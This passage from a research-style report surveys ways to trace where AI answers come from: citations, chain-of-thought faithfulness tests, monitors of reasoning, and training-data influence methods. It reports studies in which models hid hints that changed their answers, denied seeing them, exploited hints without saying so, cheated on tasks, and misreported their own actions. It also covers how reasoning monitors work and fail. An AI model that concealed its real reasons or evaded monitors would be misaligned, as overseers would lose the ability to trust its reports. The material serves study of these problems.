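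The model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citations scored an average of 71.55% for agreement with the benchmark's list of sources. This score combines the share of cited titles that are on the list with the share of listed titles that the model cited. The paper presents the 18-point gap as evidence that good citations and good answers often occur without each other. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because citing one of two correct sources earns partial credit but a partly correct answer earns none. A matching title also doesn't show that the passage supports the claim.

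To measure influence, ProvenAI removes one document at a time and generates a new answer. The document's score is

0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the cited sources)

Each change is measured from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). The system then sorts the documents into four groups. The table gives the numbers for the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality.

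| | Score reaches the threshold | Score is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 ("used") | 1 ("hallucinated citation") |
| Not cited | 7 ("uncited-influential") | 1 ("low-influence") |

The model correctly answered that both men were American and cited exactly the two sources on the benchmark's list. But seven uncited documents counted as influential, and one of the two cited documents did not. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the answer more stable.

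This is the paper's only detailed example of such a gap. The researchers switched off the removal tests for the full run because they would have required about eleven times as many model runs, so the 7,405 questions provide no evidence about influence. They caution that the results may not hold for models larger than 3 billion weights.

The threshold is another weakness. It is normally the median of the ten scores, so about half the documents count as influential even if all the effects are tiny. In this example the effects were large. The scores averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65. Removing the document behind the supposedly "hallucinated" citation therefore also changed the output considerably.

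If removing almost any document rewrites nearly the whole output, the model's wording may simply be unstable. The paper reports no control run with nothing removed. A control run with a trivial edit, such as an extra blank line, would also help show how much the wording changes for reasons unrelated to the documents' content. Without such controls, the example shows that the output was sensitive to the prompt, but not that seven uncited documents contributed information.

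### Labels for quotation, compression and inference

A bare citation also doesn't show how a source relates to the claim. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to attach one or more labelled links to each sentence of its answer. Each link identifies a document, a sentence in it and one of three relations:

- Quotation means that the answer copies the source's wording, with minor changes at most.
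- Compression means that the answer condenses information from one or more source sentences.
- Inference means that the answer draws a conclusion that the sources imply.

Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o propose links for existing answers and had human annotators check the links in two rounds. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the resulting examples. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for matching both the wording and the links of the reference answers.

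The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the model's links that were correct with the share of the reference links it found. A link counted only if its document, sentence and relation were all correct.

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
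| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Training helped with all three types, but the model still did much better on quotations than on the other two. Finding the right documents was comparatively easy. When only documents counted, 94.45% of GenProve's citations were correct, and it cited 93.16% of the documents it should have.

Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the two in the table. The comparison also favours GenProve, which had thousands of examples of how the annotators applied the labels, while the other models had only instructions and one example. The line between quotation and compression isn't always clear, because the paper includes paraphrase in its definition of compression but in one place also includes close paraphrase in its definition of quotation.

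The three labels correspond only loosely to the database definitions. Quotation resembles where-provenance, but a model that labels "$50 million" as a quotation from d1 may have copied it from d2. Compression and inference are closer to how-provenance, since a claim may depend on several sources together. But a list of links, like lineage, doesn't show whether the claim depends on all of them.

The 46 in "€46 million" would count as an inference from d1 and r, which correctly distinguishes it from a copied number but doesn't record the multiplication. A more fundamental problem is that annotators assigned the reference labels by comparing texts. Training on these labels teaches a model to describe how a source supports a sentence, but a high score doesn't show that the model used the source that way.

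### The annual report as the only citation

The table applies the seven conditions to the answer "€46 million [d1]", again assuming that neither figure is in the model's memory unless noted.

| Condition | Does the citation meet it? |
|---|---|
| Binding | No. It names a document but not the document's version, the model version or the settings. |
| Consistency | Possibly. It is accurate if the model took the $50 million from d1, but not if the figure came from d2 or model memory. |
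| Completeness | No. It omits the exchange rate, and a different rate would change the answer. |
| Fidelity | No. A reader may expect the answer to disappear without d1, but d2 would keep it in place. |
| Sufficiency and minimality | No. The annual report contains no exchange rate, so it is not enough to produce the figure in euros. |
| Typed relations | No. It doesn't show that the model computed the 46 instead of copying it. |
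| Integrity | No. Nothing in the marker would reveal a later change. |

A pointer from an interface would improve the binding by preserving the exact passage, but it would not preserve the model version or settings. Citing r as well as d1 would satisfy the condition of sufficiency and minimality. A note such as "computed as 50 × 0.92" would supply the missing relation, if the model did compute the figure. The reader would still not know whether the 50 came from d1 or d2.

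## Chain-of-thought as a record of how the answer was reached

A citation leaves out the steps between a source and an answer, but many current models write such steps down before they answer. Researchers call this text chain-of-thought. Users of earlier models got it by asking them to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to produce it at length through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. For the question about Northfield, the chain-of-thought might read:

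"The annual report gives revenue of $50 million. The tool returned 0.92 euros to the dollar. 50 × 0.92 = 46."

These sentences supply the exchange rate and the multiplication, which the bare citation lacked. Each token is also an intermediate product of the run, because later tokens depend on it. A model that has written "46", for example, can copy the number into its answer. An explanation that a user requests afterwards cannot affect the answer. The operator can log the chain-of-thought word for word, and the log is evidence of part of the computation.

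But the text also makes claims about where the answer came from, and sampling doesn't ensure that they are true. The model could write the first sentence after taking the 50 from the press release, or after model memory had already settled the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case computation and the second rationalisation.

Many researchers rely on a model's chain-of-thought without checking whether it records how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that dealt with chain-of-thought. It estimated that the central claims of 217 depended on the text matching the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, the estimate was 14 of 35. These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

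Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful explanation. Changing a step should change the answer, the answer should depend only on the stated steps, and the text should disclose every critical factor. The reasoning should also be sound, though they relax this requirement because a model can accurately report bad reasoning. Researchers cannot confirm these properties just by reading the text, so they test for them by changing the prompt or the text.

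### Planting a hint

One test checks whether a model mentions something that is known to have changed its answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain-of-thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often followed this pattern to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chain-of-thought never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

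In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to exam questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in the chain of thought 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. After a model was trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints, its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

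In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights. Young asked 498 questions with and without each hint, and found 10,276 cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in their chain-of-thought in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

| Hint | Share of switched answers that acknowledged it |
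|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The rates in Young's experiment are higher than in the earlier one, but this does not show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the earlier experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime and that the judging was more lenient. The rate can depend heavily on how the texts are judged. For Qwen3.5-27B, two ways of classifying the same texts gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A model whose answers vary between runs may also switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case there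 is no influence to mention. The procedure includes no run with a neutral sentence, so it cannot measure how often this happens.

A chain-of-thought that omits a hint is incomplete, but what it does say may still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on this ground that a chain-of-thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The omission is still serious for a provenance record, because a reader who wants to know why an answer is wrong needs the missing factor. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models went further and wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had changed their answers.

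### Editing the reasoning

Other tests leave the prompt alone and change the chain-of-thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised four of them for a model with 175 billion weights:

- Cutting short: keep only the first few sentences and ask for the answer. If it is the same as before, the remaining sentences made no difference.
- Inserting an error: have another model falsify one sentence, let the original model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
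- Paraphrasing: have another model reword the opening sentences, then let the original model continue. If accuracy drops, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.
- Filler: replace the whole text with dots. If the dots help as much as the sentences did, the benefit came from the extra computation and not from anything in the text.

In one of their questions, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and, since this was not among the options, chose 4.67%. The altered figure in the reasoning determined the answer, even though the question still contained the correct 24%.

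The chain-of-thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, and replacing it with dots gave no benefit, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden codes or silent extra computation. On seven of eight tasks, the model with 175 billion weights relied on its reasoning less than the one with 13 billion, probably because it could answer more of the questions without it. These models are long obsolete, but later researchers still use the tests.

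In the revenue example, a tester could change 0.92 to 0.95 in the chain-of-thought. If the answer became €47.5 million, the model must have used the written rate. If it stayed at €46 million, the tester would learn less, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or gone back to the tool result, which is still in the context. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote 16 for the long side of a triangle and then continued with the correct value of 13 without comment, so someone who followed the written steps would not have reached its answer.

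A test can also show that an answer depends on the chain-of-thought text without showing that it depends on the reasoning in that text. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) put the sentences of finished chains-of-thought in random order. Across eight model configurations and three datasets, this changed accuracy little, while shuffling the individual words lowered it substantially. Accuracy therefore hardly depended on the order of the steps, which makes such a text look like a derivation. This may be partly because a text that already contains the result still contains it after its sentences are shuffled. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in their paraphrasing test by rewording only the beginning of the text.

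The hint test and the editing tests can disagree about the same text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* takes texts that failed the hint test, replaces each with three dots and scores it as

F = 1 if the model's answer changes, and F = 0 if it does not

A text that omits the hint can still score 1, because the hint may have led the model to write an argument that then led to the answer. The score measures whether the answer depended on the text, and the hint test measures whether the text left something out, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other.

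A model can write correct steps and then give an answer that doesn't follow from them. For example, it could write "50 × 0.92 = 46" and then answer "€50 million". *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts the r's in "strawberry" letter by letter. It counts correctly, but when the written count is long, it answers 6 or 8 instead of 3. In related tests, small models had to report a value from much earlier in the context. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B failed all 400 times, but it succeeded 399 times when the researchers repeated the value at intervals.

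### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Ordinary prose is hard to check by machine, so researchers seldom know how often a chain-of-thought is a valid derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial arithmetic problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and the question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All numbers run from 0 to 22 and then start again, like hours on a clock. The program checks whether each written step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly.

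The experiment used small models, with 124 million weights each, trained on problems of up to 15 operations. During training, some saw the correct reasoning for each problem, and others saw reasoning from an unrelated problem, partly scrambled reasoning or no reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reasoning in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 (longer than in training) |
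|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped reasoning answered 82% of familiar problems correctly without writing a single valid derivation. Its texts named quantities from other problems. This shows that a model can learn to write text in the form of reasoning that has no bearing on its answer. The model that wrote nothing did slightly better, so the result is not evidence that bad reasoning helps. Accuracy also fell steeply as the number of operations grew. The model trained on swapped reasoning solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven, and on the longest it was close to the 15% a program would score by always answering zero.

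The scrambled texts were just as invalid, but they helped. At 15 operations, the model that wrote them scored three times as high as the one that wrote nothing. A text can therefore help a model answer correctly even when it can't be read as a derivation.

The model trained only on correct reasoning is the closest to what developers want, but its texts also became unreliable on unfamiliar problems. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid derivation rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid texts contained no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. Typically, a step used the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, two quantities equal 21, and a step that adds the wrong one still gives the right total. An assistant that took Northfield's revenue of 50 from its 50 branches would make the same kind of mistake.

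Puduppully and colleagues caution that their experiments do not measure faithfulness. A model that used the wrong quantity and wrote that it did has accurately described a mistake that happened to give the right answer, while a model that wrote faulty reasoning may have done sound work internally. They also warn against extrapolating from such small models to commercial ones. The experiments do rule out the common inference that a correct answer means the reasoning printed above it is sound.

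### Tasks that need written reasoning

The case for chain-of-thought is stronger when a model cannot do a task without it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue from the design of transformers:

1. To compute one token, information passes through the model's layers in order, from the first to the last. It cannot go back to an earlier layer.
2. The number of steps that can follow one another before the model writes a token is therefore limited.
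3. A written token re-enters the model at the first layer, and this is the only way for a result from a late layer to reach an early one.
4. A task that needs a longer sequence of steps must therefore pass some intermediate results through the written text.
5. Models learn language from human writing, so by default they use words in these texts with their ordinary meanings.

The first four points follow from the architecture, while the fifth is an observation about current models that training could undo. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the limit. They break a network's computation down into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and count how many must follow one another between two written tokens. For Google's small model Gemma 3 1B and a text of T tokens, the count is at most

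4,370 + 8 × log₂ T

At the model's maximum length, this comes to 4,490 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight. A recurrent network passes its internal state directly from one token to the next, so its count would grow in proportion to the length, and it could do far more without writing anything down.

So far, developers seem to have kept the limit low. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has grown slowly in models with public weights. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But it warns that designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words could raise the limit sharply.

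Measurements on hard tasks give this argument some support. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) collected five models' reasoning on difficult problems the models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each text on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained every step a person would need to reach the answer. Average scores were 97% to 99.9% on the first criterion and 95% to 99% on the second. The researchers state that this is not a test of faithfulness. In the terms used for sources, a high score means that the text supports the answer, but the text may not have influenced it.

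Korbak and colleagues are mainly interested in monitors, programs that read a model's reasoning and flag misconduct. A monitor does not need a complete record, because one incriminating phrase is enough to raise an alarm, and models that cheat on a task have often written phrases such as "Let's hack". How well this works varies between current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with the similarly sized GLM-5.3-Flash on tests that reward a monitor for detecting a given property and penalise false alarms. The two models scored about the same on several tasks, but on DAFT deference Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash between 0.5 and 0.6.

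Monitors can also misjudge what they read. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave three OpenAI models the full reasoning from DeepSeek-14B's analyses of program code, along with the code and the reference answers. The three voted on whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They matched the human verdict in 42% of cases, but always choosing the most common verdict would have matched it in 53%. In one case they unanimously accepted a fluent account of a security flaw that could not occur.

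### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

The argument from necessity shows that some of the work is in the text, but the text may still omit what steered that work. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on medical diagnosis, using only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They removed one fact about the patient from the prompt and compared the results over many runs. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then the fact influenced at least

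R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers. For example, if the model is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.2. The chain-of-thought should then use the fact in at least a fifth of the correct runs.

For thyroid diseases and the model Qwen3-8B, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", though the reasoning almost never used either. Rationalisation cannot explain this, because the model had no answer to rationalise before it began to write. When the researchers added the fact only at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis, the effect was just 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The facts had therefore mostly acted earlier, by changing what the model wrote without appearing in it.

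The largest model in these experiments has 31 billion weights, and bigger ones may behave differently. The researchers also expect the written reasoning to become more reliable when a model must spend many consecutive steps on a factor. For now, a list of influences drawn from the written steps would be incomplete, even though the model needed those steps to reach its diagnosis.

The argument from necessity does not apply to the revenue example, or to many everyday questions, because a model can easily multiply 50 by 0.92 or do similarly simple work without writing anything. The text is best as evidence on long, difficult tasks, but few readers will have the patience to read through it.

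### What a summary leaves out

Some providers hide the chain-of-thought and show users a summary. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal numbers, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation in the final answer. They argue that a summary may drop hesitation, abandoned attempts and corrections, all of which help a reader judge how certain the result is. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the original does not support. They did not measure how often this happens.

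Using a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which didn't require discussing anything else. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the evidence.

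The model also never read the summary as an intermediate step in producing the answer, so the summary lacks the one property that gives raw reasoning its value as evidence. Cutting the summary short or inserting an error into it would not test how the model reached the answer. A user who reads "converted the reported revenue to euros" is reading a description of reasoning that only the provider can see.

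Publishing the raw text might also put developers under pressure to train the reasoning to look harmless, which could make it less informative, as Korbak and colleagues point out. They don't recommend for or against publishing it. Other kinds of training carry a similar risk. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) mentions an easily overlooked case, in which the reasoning is accidentally included when the answer is graded. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators of whether their models' reasoning can still be monitored. Outsiders would then learn something about the model in general, but not what it wrote before a particular answer.

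### The seven conditions

The three sentences about Northfield do best on typed relations, because they present the 46 as computed from two inputs. They also name d1 and r, which form a minimal set, so they pass the fifth condition if a rerun with only those two inputs confirms it. Real chains-of-thought are often less tidy. One that also compared the press release and dismissed the article would name sources that the answer did not need, without clearly separating them from the sources it used.

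A chain of thought is both part of the run that produced the answer and a description of that run, so its consistency has to be judged separately for each role. The model did generate these tokens in this run and had them as input when it answered. But a reader cannot confirm from the text whether the model took the 50 from the annual report, or whether it multiplied or recalled the result. Studies of models' internal mechanisms have found that models sometimes misdescribe their own arithmetic. Models also sometimes report actions that they never took.

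The text fails on completeness because it can omit things that influenced the answer. If the user had added "I think it was around €60 million", the remark could have shifted the probabilities without appearing in the reasoning, as happened with the hints and the patient's sex. The text also fails on fidelity because it doesn't show how the answer would respond to changes in the sources, which is usually what a reader wants to know. Editing tests show only how the answer responds to changes in the reasoning. The three sentences, like any account of the visible steps alone, don't show what the model would do if the annual report and the press release disagreed.

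Binding and integrity depend on the operator, who would have to store the raw text together with the context, the model version and the settings, and protect it against later changes. A reader could not tell from the text alone that someone had replaced 0.92 with another rate or removed a line about the press release.

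## Attribution to training data and to internal mechanisms

Suppose a user asks for Northfield's 2025 revenue without supplying any documents or a currency tool, and the model answers "€46 million". Unless the model guessed, it recalled the figure from its training. The context then contains nothing to cite, and removal tests on it will show only that the answer doesn't need any documents. A provenance record would have to name the texts from which the model learned the figure, or at least describe the internal steps it used to recall it.

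### The effect of one training text

Training a model again without a particular text directly tests whether that text mattered to an answer. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) defines the text's leave-one-out effect as the resulting change in the model's loss on the answer, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability. Measuring this effect takes one training run per text, and a corpus can contain billions of texts.

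Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation has five steps:

1. Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over n texts as small as possible. The loss of a text z is ℓ(z) = −log P(z), where P(z) is the probability the model gives it.
2. Give z slightly more weight by adding ε × ℓ(z) to the average, where ε is a very small number. The best weights then shift by a small amount Δθ.
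3. At the best weights, the total has a slope of zero in every direction. The shift changes the slope of the average loss by H Δθ, where H (the Hessian) is a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes. The added term contributes ε ∇ℓ(z), where ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one per weight.
4. These two changes must cancel, so H Δθ + ε ∇ℓ(z) = 0. This gives Δθ = ε H⁻¹ ∇log P(z).
5. Multiplying the shift by the slopes of the answer's log-probability gives the effect on the answer:

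change in log P(answer) ≈ ε × ∇log P(answer) · H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

The part after ε is the influence of z on the answer. It is positive if the change in weights that makes z more likely also makes the answer more likely. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

This can work well in a toy model with a single weight. Suppose 100 training texts complete the phrase "Northfield's revenue was", 50 of them with "€46 million" and 50 with something else. Training sets the probability p of "€46 million" to 0.5. If the weight is log(p / (1 − p)), both slopes are 0.5 and the curvature H is 0.25, so the influence of one matching text is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1. Removing that text should lower the log-probability by 1/100, or 0.01, which takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.4950. Retraining on the other 99 texts gives 49/99, or 0.4949.

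### Facts that appear in thousands of texts

In the toy model, removing one of k texts that state the figure lowers the log-probability by about (1 − p)/k. If the corpus were 200 times as large, with 10,000 matching texts out of 20,000, removing one would lower it by about 0.00005. Responsibility also falls as the number of texts grows, from 1/10 for each of ten documents that state a fact to 0.0001 for each of 10,000.

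These tiny numbers are accurate, since no single text makes much difference. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that each data point contributes less as the training set grows. But chance can easily change a ranking based on such small effects. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same corpus produce slightly different models. If this randomness alone shifts the answer's log-probability by 0.01, nobody could detect an effect of 0.00005 by retraining once.

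Adding up the individual effects does not solve the problem. For the 50 matching texts in the toy model, the sum is −0.5, which implies that the probability would fall from 0.5 to about 0.30 if all of them were removed. In fact it would fall to zero, because no remaining text would contain the figure. *TiKMiX* (2025) calculates influence for whole groups of texts, mainly to save computing time. It adds up the texts' slopes at the current weights, so in this example it would have the same error.

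### What has to be approximated

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to avoid this problem. GradSim ignores H and only checks whether the slopes for the training text and the answer point in similar directions. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the slopes vary across texts. K-FAC, in theory the closest to the true curvature, builds H for each layer from much smaller tables. Each text also has as many slopes as the model has weights, so researchers compress them.

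The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, where the loss still curves downward in some directions and H may not have a usable inverse. The usual fix adds a constant to the curvature, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), for neural networks the modified formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This function roughly measures the effect of nudging the finished model away from one text while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they were. A model trained from the start without that text could turn out differently.

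### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The linear datamodeling score measures how well influence estimates predict the results of retraining. Researchers train models on many random subsets of a corpus and record how each model performs on a test text. They then predict each model's result by adding up the estimated influence of the texts in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no correlation.

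STRIDE, a method developed by Dagli and colleagues, applies the principle of ContextCite to training texts instead of sentences in a prompt. It selects random subsets of the corpus and, for each one, learns a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then looks for a short list of texts that would explain how all the adjustments affect the answer. If about 50 of 11.4 million texts matter, roughly 50 × ln(11,400,000 / 50) ≈ 617 subsets are enough in principle, up to a constant factor. The researchers used 1,000. In their own tests, on models with up to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE scored higher than the existing methods they compared it with and ran more than 12 times as fast as the strongest of them.

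STRIDE's introduction describes its adjustments as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but the method section explains that they require no retrained models. The adjustments are trained to improve predictions on the texts in a subset, which is only a substitute for training the model on those texts. STRIDE also rewards adjustments whose effects add up text by text. This makes the calculation possible, but the effects do not add up when texts repeat the same fact.

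Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether the texts with the highest influence contain the fact in question:

1. They trained a small model of the GPT-2 type on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland".
2. For each fact it had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common.
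3. They trained a second model on what was left.
4. For facts that only the first model knew, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

Of 3,221 facts with enough mentions in the corpus, the first model knew 20.5%, or about 660. The second model missed 261 of these but still got roughly 400 right, even though the sentences most likely to have taught them had been removed. The search may have missed some mentions, and the test was multiple choice, so the second model may have ranked some answers correctly without knowing the fact. But models also learn facts indirectly, so a record that listed every training sentence stating a fact could still omit texts that would have been enough to teach it.

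Influence functions recovered the removed sentences poorly. At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names, or 35% for a model trained on a different corpus. These figures come from a favourable setup, in which the ranking compares a true statement with a false one and the researcher has to know which is true. With K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, probably because the researchers scaled all slopes to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a short text.

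The influence scores could still be right despite these results. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France may make "Paris" a more likely answer to a question about capitals. A training sentence can influence an answer without supporting it, just as a passage in the context can. A direct test of the scores would be to retrain the model without the ten top-ranked sentences, which the researchers didn't do.

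### Results for larger models

Researchers have calculated influence for much larger models, but mostly without checking it by retraining. According to *TiKMiX*, a team at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with 50 billion weights in 2023. Sindlinger and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Ruis and others, which used models with 7 and 35 billion weights, found documents stating the relevant fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another 2025 study, by Chang and others, TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding texts that state a fact. BM25 is a standard search formula that counts shared words and counts rare words more heavily.

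*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the same gap between influential texts and texts that state the fact, and says the gap narrows as models grow. If so, results from small models may understate how well the method would work on a current assistant.

At these sizes, the evidence consists largely of examples. Dagli and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to prove that √2 is irrational. It wrote a proof with the right structure but faulty algebra, and STRIDE traced the structure to proofs about √3 and ∛3 in the training data. This link is plausible and a useful clue to the cause of the error, but nobody retrained the model without those proofs to see whether the answer changed. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* includes a retraining test on a model with 6.9 billion weights, but only for fine-tuning,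 the later stage in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset.

### Searching the corpus for the same words

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids these estimates by looking for exact matches. It works for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The largest of these models has 32 billion weights, and its training data contain about 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes a few seconds:

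1. An index of the whole corpus, sorted like a dictionary, lets the software look up any sequence of words quickly.
2. The software finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the corpus.
3. It keeps the longest and most distinctive of them, since a phrase such as "in the course of the year" says little about the origin of an answer.
4. It retrieves documents that contain these passages and ranks them by how closely they resemble the conversation as a whole.

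The search returns real training documents that a reader can open, whereas citations added after the answer is complete may point to sources that were never in the training corpus. But because the search starts from the finished text, it returns the same documents whether the model learned the words from them, learned them elsewhere or composed them itself. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

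The revenue example shows both false matches and missed ones. "€46 million" probably appears many times in a large corpus, mostly in texts about other companies. An article that gives Northfield's revenue as "forty-six million euros" would not match, even if the model had learned the figure from it.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) look for documents that support an answer even if the wording differs. They trained nine open models further on a corpus called FakeWiki, so they knew which documents the models had seen, and then ranked the documents for each answer. The best ordinary search method scored 37.3 out of 100 for placing the right documents in the top ten. A ranking program trained for the task scored 52.2. Here too, the target is the document that best supports the answer, so if two documents state the same fact, the ranking can't show which one the model learned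 it from.

### Models built to report their sources

Another approach is to design a model so that its sources are easier to trace. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) presents PRISM, a model that predicts using prototypes, which are traces of training data that it learns to store. For each token it produces, PRISM shows which prototypes were active and how much each raised or lowered the token's score. These numbers are part of the calculation that produces the token, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

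So far, PRISM links tokens to other tokens and their immediate contexts. For "€46 million", it could show that the model drew on places where similar figures follow similar words, but not that the figure came from a particular annual report. The paper proposes describing each document by the set of prototypes it uses and training the model to keep unrelated documents apart. It does not aim for complete separation, because useful concepts come from many documents at once. For the same reason, some answers may not be traceable to a short list of documents.

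Many models now learn partly from text that other models wrote. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, this adds a second layer of unknown sources behind the first. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) trace answers through one such layer in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, which studies distillation, where a "student" model learns to imitate the reasoning of a larger "teacher". For each sentence of the trained student's answer, they compare the probabilities given by the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. If the teacher gives the sentence a much higher probability than the original student did, they attribute it to the teacher. If the teacher and the original student give it roughly the same probability but the trained student gives it a different one, usually higher, they count it as something the student could already do and that distillation encouraged.

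On hard mathematics and science questions, more than 70% of the sentences fell into these two groups on average. The comparison takes little compute because it requires no retraining. But it shows only which model a sentence resembles. The teacher and the student may both have learned the sentence from the same web page, which the method would miss.

### Attribution graphs

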